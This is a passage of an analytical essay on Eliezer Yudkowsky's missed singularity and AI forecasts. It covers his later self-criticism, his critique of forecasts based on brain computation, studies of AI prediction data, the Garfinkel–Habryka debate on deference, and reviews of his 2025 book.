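Yudkowsky's own earlier writing was more exposed to this criticism than Kurzweil's. His "hoped-for timeline" of October 1999 gave both a date and an hour for the singularity. A plan with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed if the previous ones have, has only a 35 per cent chance of working. This is an argument against particular scenarios, but it doesn't show that their dates were too early, because AI could have arrived in 2008 by a route he had not imagined. A forecast of AI by 2008 is more probable without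 the details, but it still needs other evidence.

### The mistakes he described in 2008

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about his intellectual mistakes, including at least one a day from 15 to 19 September (GreaterWrong, 2008). In "My Childhood Death Spiral" he wrote that his admiration for intelligence had reinforced itself until he saw intelligence as the answer to almost everything. In "A Prodigy of Refutation" he explained that he had been so good at finding flaws in other people's ideas that he trusted his own too much.

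"Raised in Technophilia" describes how slow he was to accept that a technology's dangers might outweigh its benefits. In the copy on Read the Sequences, he dates his first doubts to 1997 or 1998, when he noticed other enthusiasts saying foolish things about how easy molecular nanotechnology would be to manage. He had started to doubt nanotechnology but not AI, which helps explain why the plan he published in 2000 treated nanotechnology as the danger and AI as the remedy.

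Yudkowsky considered his view of morality the more embarrassing error. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he wrote that he had taken a "mysterious view" of it in 1997. As one LessWrong reader summarised his old reasoning, if real moral values exist, a superintelligence will probably discover them. If they do not, the present world is worth no more than one in which an AI has killed everybody. Either way, he had nothing to lose by building a superintelligence as soon as possible. The first part fails because a machine can know what people value without caring about it. The second fails because people have good reason to care whether they survive, even if no moral facts exist independently of them.

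Although none of these errors concerned a date, the one about morality had been his main reason for wanting an early date, because if superintelligence is certain to be good, more people die with every year of delay. About 55 million people died in 2008, out of a world population of about 6.7 billion. But if superintelligence might kill everyone, caution matters far more than speed. Cutting that risk by even one percentage point would save 67 million lives on average, counting only people already alive, which is more than would be lost in a year's delay.

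In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had concluded he should not go ahead until he knew the AI would be safe. This was a change of goal rather than a new forecast. Someone who made this change could keep the same probabilities for each year as in 2001, but now hope that superintelligence would not arrive in the early years.

### Why an estimate of the brain does not fix a date

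Yudkowsky set out his case against the method itself in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Yudkowsky wrote it mostly as a series of imaginary conversations with people who had forecast AI from facts about biology, beginning with Moravec in 1988. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph and extend;
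- how much researchers know about building a mind, which nobody knows how to plot;
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

The computing power required for AI falls as knowledge improves, while the computing power available rises. AI becomes possible when the available power reaches the required level. This supports a forecast that AI will arrive eventually, but people who can see only one of these trends cannot say when.

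The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, the computers of 1999 fall short, by some factor, of the power an AI would have needed given what was known at the time. Computing power then doubles every two years, and better knowledge halves the requirement at one of three rates.

| Shortfall in 1999 | Requirement halves every year | Every three years | Every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
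| A thousand | 2006 | 2011 | 2016 |
| A million | 2012 | 2023 | 2032 |
| A trillion | 2026 | 2047 | 2065 |

Moore's law gives only the two-year doubling time, not how much more computing power AI needs. An estimate of the brain's computing power would fill that gap only if the first AI needed about as much computing power as a brain, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see at once that brains and computers use electricity differently. He thought they missed the same point about computation because they know so little about how brains use it or how a future AI would.

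The comparison with electricity is somewhat unfair, because calculation is much closer than power consumption to what a brain is for. Yudkowsky gave his imaginary Moravec a better argument, which was that blind evolution produced a human mind using roughly 10 trillion operations per second. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should manage it too once they have that much computing power, or perhaps a hundred times more to allow for their mistakes. Yudkowsky answered that by this argument the supercomputers of the day should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

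Earlier in the conversation, the imaginary Moravec had offered to widen the forecast to between 2000 and 2020, to allow for a thousandfold error either way. Yudkowsky had rejected that too. He invented a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could get a date from it without knowing the current minimum, and putting a wide range around a made-up minimum would not help. The same objection applies to his own October 2001 range, which he had made by widening a guess.

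The most recent forecast Yudkowsky criticized in the essay came from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the computing needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain and gave a median date of 2050. He noted that this was thirty years ahead, the same interval that Charles Platt had mocked in the forecasts of the 1980s.

His stronger objection was that the report treated advances in knowledge as a steady improvement that halves the computation needed for a given task every two or three years. Between 2006 and 2021 that would be a factor of about 50, so researchers should have been able to match the AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing power. He thought this was plainly false, since the networks of 2006 stopped improving when researchers made them deeper. Christiano's chess comparison, posted in the comments, partly supports him,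 because old chess programs could not reach recent standards with any practical amount of computing power.

Yudkowsky also raised an objection on the report's behalf that he could not fully answer. He had called its estimate uninformative and its date too late, but an estimate that carries no information cannot be wrong in a known direction. He accepted that there was "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He held that the method provided very little information about the date, and that he expected AI sooner for other reasons. He did not set out those reasons as a calculation, so readers could check his criticism of the report much more easily than his alternative.

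In the comments, Jacob Cannell agreed with Shulman that hardware was important and that Yudkowsky had caricatured Moravec. But he thought computers were by then at or near parity with the brain, so most of the uncertainty was about software. That makes Yudkowsky's criticism stronger in the 2020s than it was in 1988. When computers were a thousand times too slow, knowing when they would catch up gave at least a rough earliest date, but once they have caught up, the hardware graph is little help in estimating the remaining wait.

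### What he said about his own early figures

Luke Muehlhauser read a draft of Yudkowsky's 2021 essay and thought Yudkowsky should acknowledge his own forecasts, which he had not planned to discuss. Yudkowsky wrote the request into the dialogue and quoted his 1999 estimate that a superhuman seed AI would arrive in 2020. He added that forecasting AI from biology also "didn't work when a certain teenager tried it".

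However, he disliked using himself as evidence, and objected to people who make a mistake when young and then argue that nobody else could do better. The objection is partly fair, because his failure in 1999 does not prove that a careful team would fail in 2020. But the failure is some evidence, and the essay itself relies on a history of failed forecasts that includes his.

He also partly defended his younger self. He recalled wanting to ignore the hardware estimates and try to build an AI before the hardware was predicted to be sufficient, because people were dying for lack of one. He had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He wrote that, for all he knew in 1999, six years of hard work might have been enough, and that the correct answer to when AI would arrive was "I don't know".

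This is a reasonable defence of the 2005 target, which he had always distinguished from a forecast. It doesn't cover the 2021 date, which he calculated from the brain's raw processing power. It also doesn't cover his October 2001 claim that a singularity in 2050 was absurd, because someone who doesn't know when a singularity will happen has no grounds for ruling out a date 49 years away.

In the essay he repeated, almost unchanged, his January 2001 argument about the slowness of neurons and his early view that a skilled builder could create a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. Twenty years earlier this view had helped him bring the date forward to 2008, but he now treated it as a reason not to calculate a date from the brain at all.

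Yudkowsky had rejected the method that dated the start of the intelligence explosion, but he still believed in the explosion and in the idea behind the shrinking doublings. He recalled asking Kurzweil, at a talk in about 2004, why Moore's law should continue at its old pace for decades after machines reached human ability, when AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people could spend thousands of subjective years on chip design. Kurzweil replied that the AIs' faster research would keep the law on track. Yudkowsky thought this confused the trend with its cause, because human minds had produced the trend and it should change when faster minds took over.

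He declined to name a year for AI's arrival and called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. He recommended a general policy that does not depend on having more than two years' warning. He gave the examples of the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, which people had foreseen, but which some still thought were fifty years away shortly before each arrived.

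Yudkowsky believed that people who could predict when AI would arrive should also be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. His own nearest-term prediction in the essay was that GPT models that were simply made larger and trained with the methods of 2021 would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since built language models that can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They also added new kinds of training, so this is not an exact test of his prediction, but progress along that route went much further than he expected.

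Yudkowsky and Nate Soares again gave no date for superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They thought the result of building a superintelligence was much easier to predict than the year it would be built. By then Yudkowsky's aim was the opposite of what it had been in 2000. He had written in 2021 that he did not want to bring AI any closer, even to win an argument, and in the book he and Soares called for governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

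### Max More and the present-day list

Max More, who co-founded *Extropy*, has become more cautious in his near-term expectations. In June 2025 he published *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, the first essay in a series, and followed it in August with *The Non-Singular Singularity*. He argues that companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers, and that regulation and public distrust cause further delay. He therefore expects a surge of progress rather than an explosion. He had made much the same case in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge.

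These constraints would delay the effects of superintelligence more than its arrival. Vinge defines the singularity as the creation of a greater-than-human mind, and a laboratory could create one long before the rest of the economy adapted. But More also doubts that human-level AI leads quickly to superintelligence, because making a mind faster does not necessarily make it better at the hardest problems. His doubt challenges an assumption that Good, Vinge and most of the early forecasts relied on.

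One reader of the series pointed out that US productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020, the opposite of what an approaching singularity should produce. The figures are good evidence against a smooth acceleration over those seventy years, but much weaker evidence against a phase change like Clemmensen's, which would not show up in the trend until it happened.

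Max More also doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, according to Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*. Prisco's own opinion has moved the other way. When he joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, he enjoyed its optimism but found its timelines unrealistic. Recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful about all the technologies the Extropians discussed. Both men have seen this progress, so they probably disagree about how far current methods will go.

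The list's successor, ExI Chat, still receives messages about dates. In one from November 2025, *When will the singularity happen?*, Clark (2025) quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Amodei guessed that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be broadly better than all humans at almost everything. Clark wrote that if these people were right, Kurzweil's date was still far too conservative. Clark gave that date as 2039, recently revised from 2045. He chose the three because he thought they knew the most about AI, but they were also raising money to build it. They were also mostly talking about AI that surpasses people, which is not the same as a singularity unless one quickly follows the other.

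Russell Standish, who answered on another list that received the message, thought Kurzweil's estimate of 15 to 20 years was more accurate. He set a higher standard for the singularity than Clark did, requiring a superhuman AI that could improve both itself and its hardware, and also AI control of the means of production. He thought the superhuman AI would "maybe" arrive by the end of the decade. He had been using an AI programming assistant and compared it to an intern who makes many beginner's mistakes but sometimes finds the fault on the first try.

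By April 2026, Standish had barely changed his date for the singularity, although he now thought artificial general intelligence already existed. These views are consistent if the remaining obstacles are factories, energy and the cost of running the machines, all of which he mentioned.

In the same exchange, Clark drew the opposite lesson from the progress. He said Kurzweil had predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029, by holding a conversation that people could not tell from a human's. Clark thought machines had clearly done so by 2023, and took this as a reason to expect the singularity early as well. But holding a convincing conversation turned out not to require the abilities that Standish was waiting for, so passing the test six years early is little evidence of when those abilities will come.

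## What outside studies and critics concluded

Later writers used the missed dates as evidence about how people forecast AI and how far to trust Yudkowsky's warnings. Those studying forecasting wrote first, and looked for habits that might explain why people pick one year over another.

### Kelly's list

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, suggested that people base their predicted dates for the singularity on their own life expectancy. His post *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog The Technium, starts with an observation by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, that some of her male colleagues hoped to live forever by uploading their minds. They assumed that the first superhuman AI would quickly develop the technology, so they only had to survive until someone built one.

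In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates people had publicly given for uploading with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every person. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so Kelly and a researcher collected all the singularity dates they could find and charted them against the forecasters' birthdates. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies, and Kelly named his "law" after him and Maes.

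Maes had found that forecasters' dates fell close to the end of their own lives. Kelly's law is weaker, holding only that most favourable predictions fall somewhere within the forecaster's lifetime. Even so, Kelly's list gave it little support. He assumed that everyone would live to 100, so a thirty-year-old could name any of the next seventy years and still fit the law, yet only about half the forecasters expected the singularity before they died.

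He also noted that 2040 was both the average predicted date and the year by which most baby boomers would be dead. But the two could coincide even if individuals' predictions were unrelated to their lifespans.

Kelly's list gave Yudkowsky's date as 2005 and Bostrom's as 2004. Later, on LessWrong, a commenter who knew several of the people listed called the data "just terrible quality". Yudkowsky's 2005 was the low end of a range. Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole twenty-first century and beyond, so 2004 badly misrepresented him. Kelly also didn't use low ends consistently. He listed 2070 for Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500" years. The list left out well-known people who expected superintelligent AI only long after their own deaths. The commenter recommended asking living forecasters for a range of years, and choosing them by something other than their willingness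 to announce a date.

Correcting Yudkowsky's entry would not have changed Kelly's result, because Yudkowsky could expect to be alive in both 2005 and 2020. Yudkowsky had also named the year Kelly listed as his preferred target.

Maes's stronger claim fails for both of the main forecasters in this history. Yudkowsky will turn seventy in 2049, 41 years after his 2008 date and 28 years after his 2021 date. Clemmensen was in his fifties in October 2001, so he would turn seventy between 2011 and 2021, five to fifteen years after his date of 2006. If each man had dated the singularity by his own death, their forecasts should have been about thirty years apart, as their ages were. In the exchange about age that Yudkowsky relayed in October 2001, Clemmensen expected the singularity only two to four years sooner than Yudkowsky did.

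The supposed motive, a wish to escape death, doesn't fit Yudkowsky's dates well either. It might lead a young man to prefer 2050 to 2080, but he could expect to be alive in both 2008 and 2040. Yudkowsky did want an early date because other people were dying, but that reason doesn't depend on his own age.

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, tested the law on a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions of human-level AI. In 12 cases, or 22 per cent, the predicted date fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen that close. They concluded that the data did not support the law.

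The AI Impacts project later revised the same data and found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, so age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reasonably cautions that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, so forecasts of uploading or the singularity might still follow the pattern.

### The 15-to-25-year cluster

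Armstrong and Sotala were not entirely outsiders, since the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, paid for the database they used. To build it, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, broadly defined to include philosophical arguments that computers could never think. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

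Few forecasters had written anything as convenient as "a 50 per cent chance by 2030", so Armstrong reduced each statement to one year:

- If the forecaster gave an even chance by some year, he used that year.
- If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the source was a survey of experts, he used the median expert's answer.
- If the forecast was for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used its date without adjusting it.

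He had to make judgement calls about phrases such as "within thirty years", which might mean a range or a deadline.

Forecasters most often predicted a wait of roughly 15 to 25 years, and those with relevant expertise did so about as often as journalists, writers and other amateurs.

| Group | Dated predictions | AI expected in 16 to 25 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
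| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |

Experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala had expected them to do badly. People develop good judgement on tasks that they repeat often and that give quick feedback, such as forecasting the next day's weather. Nobody had yet built a human-level AI, so people who predicted one got almost no feedback. Yudkowsky had no formal training when he published his first predicted date, but on this evidence a computer scientist would not have been much more reliable.

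The study's most useful distinction for judging the early singularitarians' forecasts is between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work whose pace people can estimate from past experience, such as the steady improvement of chips. Insight is an unexpected idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. A forecast from Moore's law treats AI as grind, so the forecaster has to show that no new insight is needed. Yudkowsky's calculation of a 2021 date did not show this. His 2005 date depended on insight arriving within a few years, which he had even less basis for predicting.

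Forecasters who always say "25 years" can be rational. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the expected decay of a promethium-145 atom is always 25 years away too, because the atom has about a 4 per cent chance of decaying each year, however long it has already lasted. Someone who thought AI depended on a lucky discovery, with the same odds every year, could reasonably keep giving the same wait. Yudkowsky and Clemmensen couldn't use this defence, because they thought growing computing power made the singularity more likely every year.

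They did not keep giving the same wait, either. The next table applies Armstrong's rules to the main dates.

| Forecast | Year by Armstrong's rules | Years ahead | Within 15–25 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: 2005–2030 | 2017 | 24 | Yes |
| Clemmensen, 1996: by 2006 | 2006 | 10 | No |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: 2021 | 2021 | 25 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 1997: 2008 | 2008 | 11 | No |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: 2020 | 2020 | 21 | Yes |
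| Leitl, 2000: about 2020 | 2020 | 20 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001: 2005–2020 | 2012 | 11 | No |

If Yudkowsky worked out the 2021 date as late as 2001, it was then 20 years away and still inside the cluster. The study omits the 2005 and 2010 targets because it classifies plans separately from timelines.

A habit of saying "about twenty years" could explain the forecasts for around 2020, but not the unusually early ones for 2006 and 2008, which the forecasters had reached through their own arguments.

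### Later work on the same predictions

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the project cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates and entries that were not really about general AI, and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. It also dropped repeated predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. Under that rule, the dates Yudkowsky gave between 1996 and 2001 can count as only one prediction, which is sensible because he drew them from overlapping beliefs.

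In the revised data, people still expected similar waits whether they made their predictions before or after 2000. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this is weak evidence that forecasters always expect a similar wait.

AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The median was 2031 for the eight futurists who made predictions before 2000. Clemmensen and Yudkowsky gave dates of 2006 and 2008, more than twenty years earlier. The comparison is rough because the group is small and their dates were for the singularity rather than human-level AI.

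The project also compared people who had volunteered a date in public with similar people who had answered surveys. The survey answers were about a decade later, though only about half the surveys showed a clear difference. A commenter on Armstrong's August 2012 write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, had suggested that people are more likely to bring up the subject if they think AI is close, which could explain the difference. The Extropians' dates were all volunteered, so the subscribers who never posted one probably expected a longer wait.

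Armstrong and Sotala examined 15 predictions that had already failed and found that the predicted waits looked much like those in the whole database, so they suspected that newer forecasts had the same faults. This finding needs more caution because, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones. A recent prediction can have failed only if its date was close. In 2012, Clemmensen's forecast from 1996 had failed, but Yudkowsky's from the same year had not, because 2021 was still in the future.

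The common view that early researchers were wildly optimistic is also based on very few people. The dataset has six predictions from before 1980, all for AI within thirty years. But the 63 researchers Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s were more cautious than those six, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

Armstrong acknowledged that AI might be imminent "this time round". The median date in both versions of the data is 2030, which is still in the future and looks more plausible after the progress of the early 2020s than it did in 2012.

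The database includes a forecast Armstrong himself made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he explained that he no longer stood by the date but had counted it anyway, as a non-expert prediction. Ten years later, people were arguing about whether to count Yudkowsky's disowned forecasts too.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, nominally an April Fool's joke, announcing that his institute's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He thought people would almost certainly fail to make AI safe. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that readers were adopting this view mainly because Yudkowsky held it, and replied in June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

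In this debate, deferring to someone means moving your estimate towards theirs because you trust their judgement, whether or not you have checked their reasons. Garfinkel thought people should still read Yudkowsky's arguments. He objected only to giving Yudkowsky's probabilities more weight than those of other intelligent people who had spent a long time on the subject.

Garfinkel considered two early forecasts clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In about 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to become superhuman around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also quoted the documentation for Flare, the Institute's programming language, in which the Institute promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

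Garfinkel's later examples were more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement making a few deep discoveries and building an AI that could reprogram itself. He thought the economy might grow by many orders of magnitude in a very short time once such an AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought this scenario required much stronger evidence than Yudkowsky gave, and that the importance of computing power and data in recent AI counted against it. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive.

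Garfinkel acknowledged the limits of his evidence. He called the examples "cherry-picked", mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice, and estimated about a 50 per cent chance that he would need to correct something in the post.

### Youth, disavowal and selection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the nanotechnology example was like criticising someone's old high-school essays. He said he could find worse opinions from any leader of the effective altruism movement if he went back far enough, and offered some of his own. Yudkowsky was barely twenty in 1999 and had since disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

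Garfinkel replied that teenagers don't usually conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to prevent it. Yudkowsky's early belief was also very similar to his later one about AI. This is a good answer to the comparison with a school essay, but his age at the time still matters, because someone can remain drawn to dramatic conclusions and still become much better at judging evidence over twenty years.

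Another commenter pointed out that people can disown an opinion but not erase a failed prediction from their record. Habryka answered that a forecaster who visibly learns from mistakes deserves more trust than one who would make the same prediction again. Garfinkel agreed that this mattered but had not found a post where Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology mistake had taught him about forecasting.

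Yudkowsky had done some of this in his 2006 message to the SL4 list and his 2021 essay, but he did not examine in either one why he had been wrong about nanotechnology.

One of Yudkowsky's excuses in 2021 doesn't hold up. He wrote that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts, and that nobody should expect his younger self to have done so. But he had given percentages himself in June 1999 and in his plan of 2000. A commenter added that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific questions since 1990. Yudkowsky argued more convincingly that giving definite dates had let him be clearly wrong and notice it, whereas someone who hides behind a very wide range may never find out that their reasoning was bad.

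The disavowal also doesn't cover everything Garfinkel quoted. Around 2005, Yudkowsky was still advertising for a very small team of brilliant programmers, and thought his newer theory of AI would reduce the number of people needed. By then he had rejected his early views on AI safety, but apparently not the idea that a few people with the right theory could build AI.

Habryka also defended the Institute's range of 2005 to 2020, noting that the Institute called it "only a guess". He thought it sounded like a 70 per cent confidence range rather than a 90 per cent one. Yudkowsky's October 2001 post contradicts this reading, because in it he gave exactly those years a 90 per cent probability.

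That post is a single forecast by a 22-year-old man, but it is better evidence of overconfidence than either of the forecasts Garfinkel called clear failures, because it states a numerical confidence level. A perfectly calibrated forecaster misses a 90 per cent range one time in ten, while an overconfident one might miss half the time. If a reader initially thinks these two descriptions equally likely, one miss shifts the odds to five to one in favour of overconfidence.

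Habryka's complaint about selection is harder to answer. Suppose a careful forecaster gets 40 per cent of bold predictions wrong and a reckless one gets 80 per cent wrong. If a critic picks two predictions at random, both are four times as likely to be wrong if the reckless forecaster made them. But a critic who searches through twenty predictions will almost always find two errors, whichever forecaster made them, so the errors barely help to tell the two apart.

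Garfinkel later explained that, while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. The failures would have been strong evidence if Garfinkel had identified the belief behind each stage before checking how it turned out. But he had picked the examples that came to mind and doubted that he could defend them as representative, so he called them cherry-picked.

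### Ngo and Shah on what trust is for

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had helped invent the subject, and Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who does that. He argued that people who never make bold claims avoid embarrassing misses but contribute few new ideas. Ngo wanted readers to correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence and still give his general outlook a lot of weight.

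He illustrated this with a hypothetical project that is worth funding only if some of Yudkowsky's central claims are true. Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90 per cent chance, and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. A donor who halved Yudkowsky's figure and then gave it 30 per cent of the total weight would reach a combined estimate of about 20 per cent, only twice what it would be if the donor ignored him.

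Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the numbers mattered far more than this. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, a figure he had only heard second-hand attributed to Yudkowsky, preventing a deadly pandemic helps humanity's long-term survival in one case in 10,000. If the risk is 50 per cent, it helps in one case in two, so the work is worth 5,000 times as much. He also thought Ngo's example left out disagreements about how much good a project would do if it worked.

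Ngo's point is strongest for researchers deciding which ideas to explore, since they lose little by taking a good idea from an overconfident source. Shah's is stronger for funders choosing between causes. The missed dates matter mainly to funders, because they show a problem with Yudkowsky's probabilities rather than his ability to come up with ideas.

After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion. His examples gave a reason to trust Yudkowsky less, but he hadn't weighed this against Yudkowsky's long experience and original work. He said that in a second version he would either defend the conclusion properly or present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also add caveats to one of the later examples or drop it.

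He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, though he admitted that someone might be able to make a similar list for other public intellectuals. He also didn't accept that being early makes someone reliable. The first person to believe something may have seen the evidence before others did, or may just need less evidence to be convinced.

### The missed dates in reviews of the 2025 book

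The early forecasts reached a wider audience when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that people have often ignored warnings of catastrophe, with leaded petrol and Chernobyl among its examples. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) responds that many predicted catastrophes also never happened, citing Malthus, the Y2K bug and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

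The reviewer combines two claims that Garfinkel had kept apart. In the 1999 text, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive in 2010. He gave no year for the destruction of humanity, and even allowed for repeated wars and recoveries before civilisation either ended or built a superintelligence. The reviewer's underlying point still holds, because Yudkowsky did expect the danger soon and the technology never came.

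According to the review, the mistake is a reason for readers to watch for motivated reasoning, but a person can be overconfident and a "serial doom-monger" and still be right.

Other reviewers treated Yudkowsky's past differently or set it aside. Transformer's *Book Review* describes how he went from trying to build a superhuman mind to warning people about one. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also judges the case by its premises.

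The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew almost the opposite lesson from the record when he wrote about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He regretted that he had needed to see real AI progress, as well as the authors' writing, before he took the danger seriously, and he credited them with seeing further ahead than he did. Yudkowsky was badly wrong about the dates, but he was also one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could be dangerous.

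### What a missed date implies about a later claim

Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology machines would arrive by about 2010 and that people would then use them to destroy the world. The first prediction was wrong, but the second remains untested because nobody has built the machines. A forecaster can be decades wrong about when a technology will arrive and still be right about what it would do. The central claim of the 2025 book is also conditional, since it describes what would happen if someone built a superintelligence and names no year.

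The later claim also doesn't depend on many of the premises behind the early dates. The book's argument doesn't rely on an estimate of the brain's computing power or a date for the first assembler, so an error in either, even by a factor of a thousand, wouldn't change the case for or against the danger of AI.

Yudkowsky's forecasts for 2005 to 2010 assumed that a small team with the right ideas could build a superhuman AI on modest computers, and in 2008 he still pictured AI arriving that way. His early warnings relied on the same premise. If an AI can go from a basement project to overwhelming power within days, people have almost no time to notice a mistake and fix it. The missed dates are some evidence that a small team cannot build such an AI, because one tried and got nowhere near. But they are not evidence about how fast an AI could improve itself, because the Institute never had one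 that could.

Garfinkel and Habryka disagreed about how much the case for AI risk depends on speed. Garfinkel thought a sudden jump was a core premise of the classic arguments and often their starting point. Habryka thought it made little difference whether AI took a week or a year to pass far beyond human ability, since people would probably be unprepared either way. He agreed that the situation would be very different if AI stayed at roughly human level for five years or more.

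Readers who can follow the argument for AI risk can judge its premises directly, so the author's record matters little to them. Others have to decide how much to trust the author, and the missed dates give them good reason to treat a stated 95 or 99 per cent as something lower.

In 2000, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about nanotechnology and, by his own later account, far too optimistic about AI. He was more confident than his evidence justified both times. Because the mistakes ran in opposite directions, they are not a reason to assume that he always errs on the side of doom.
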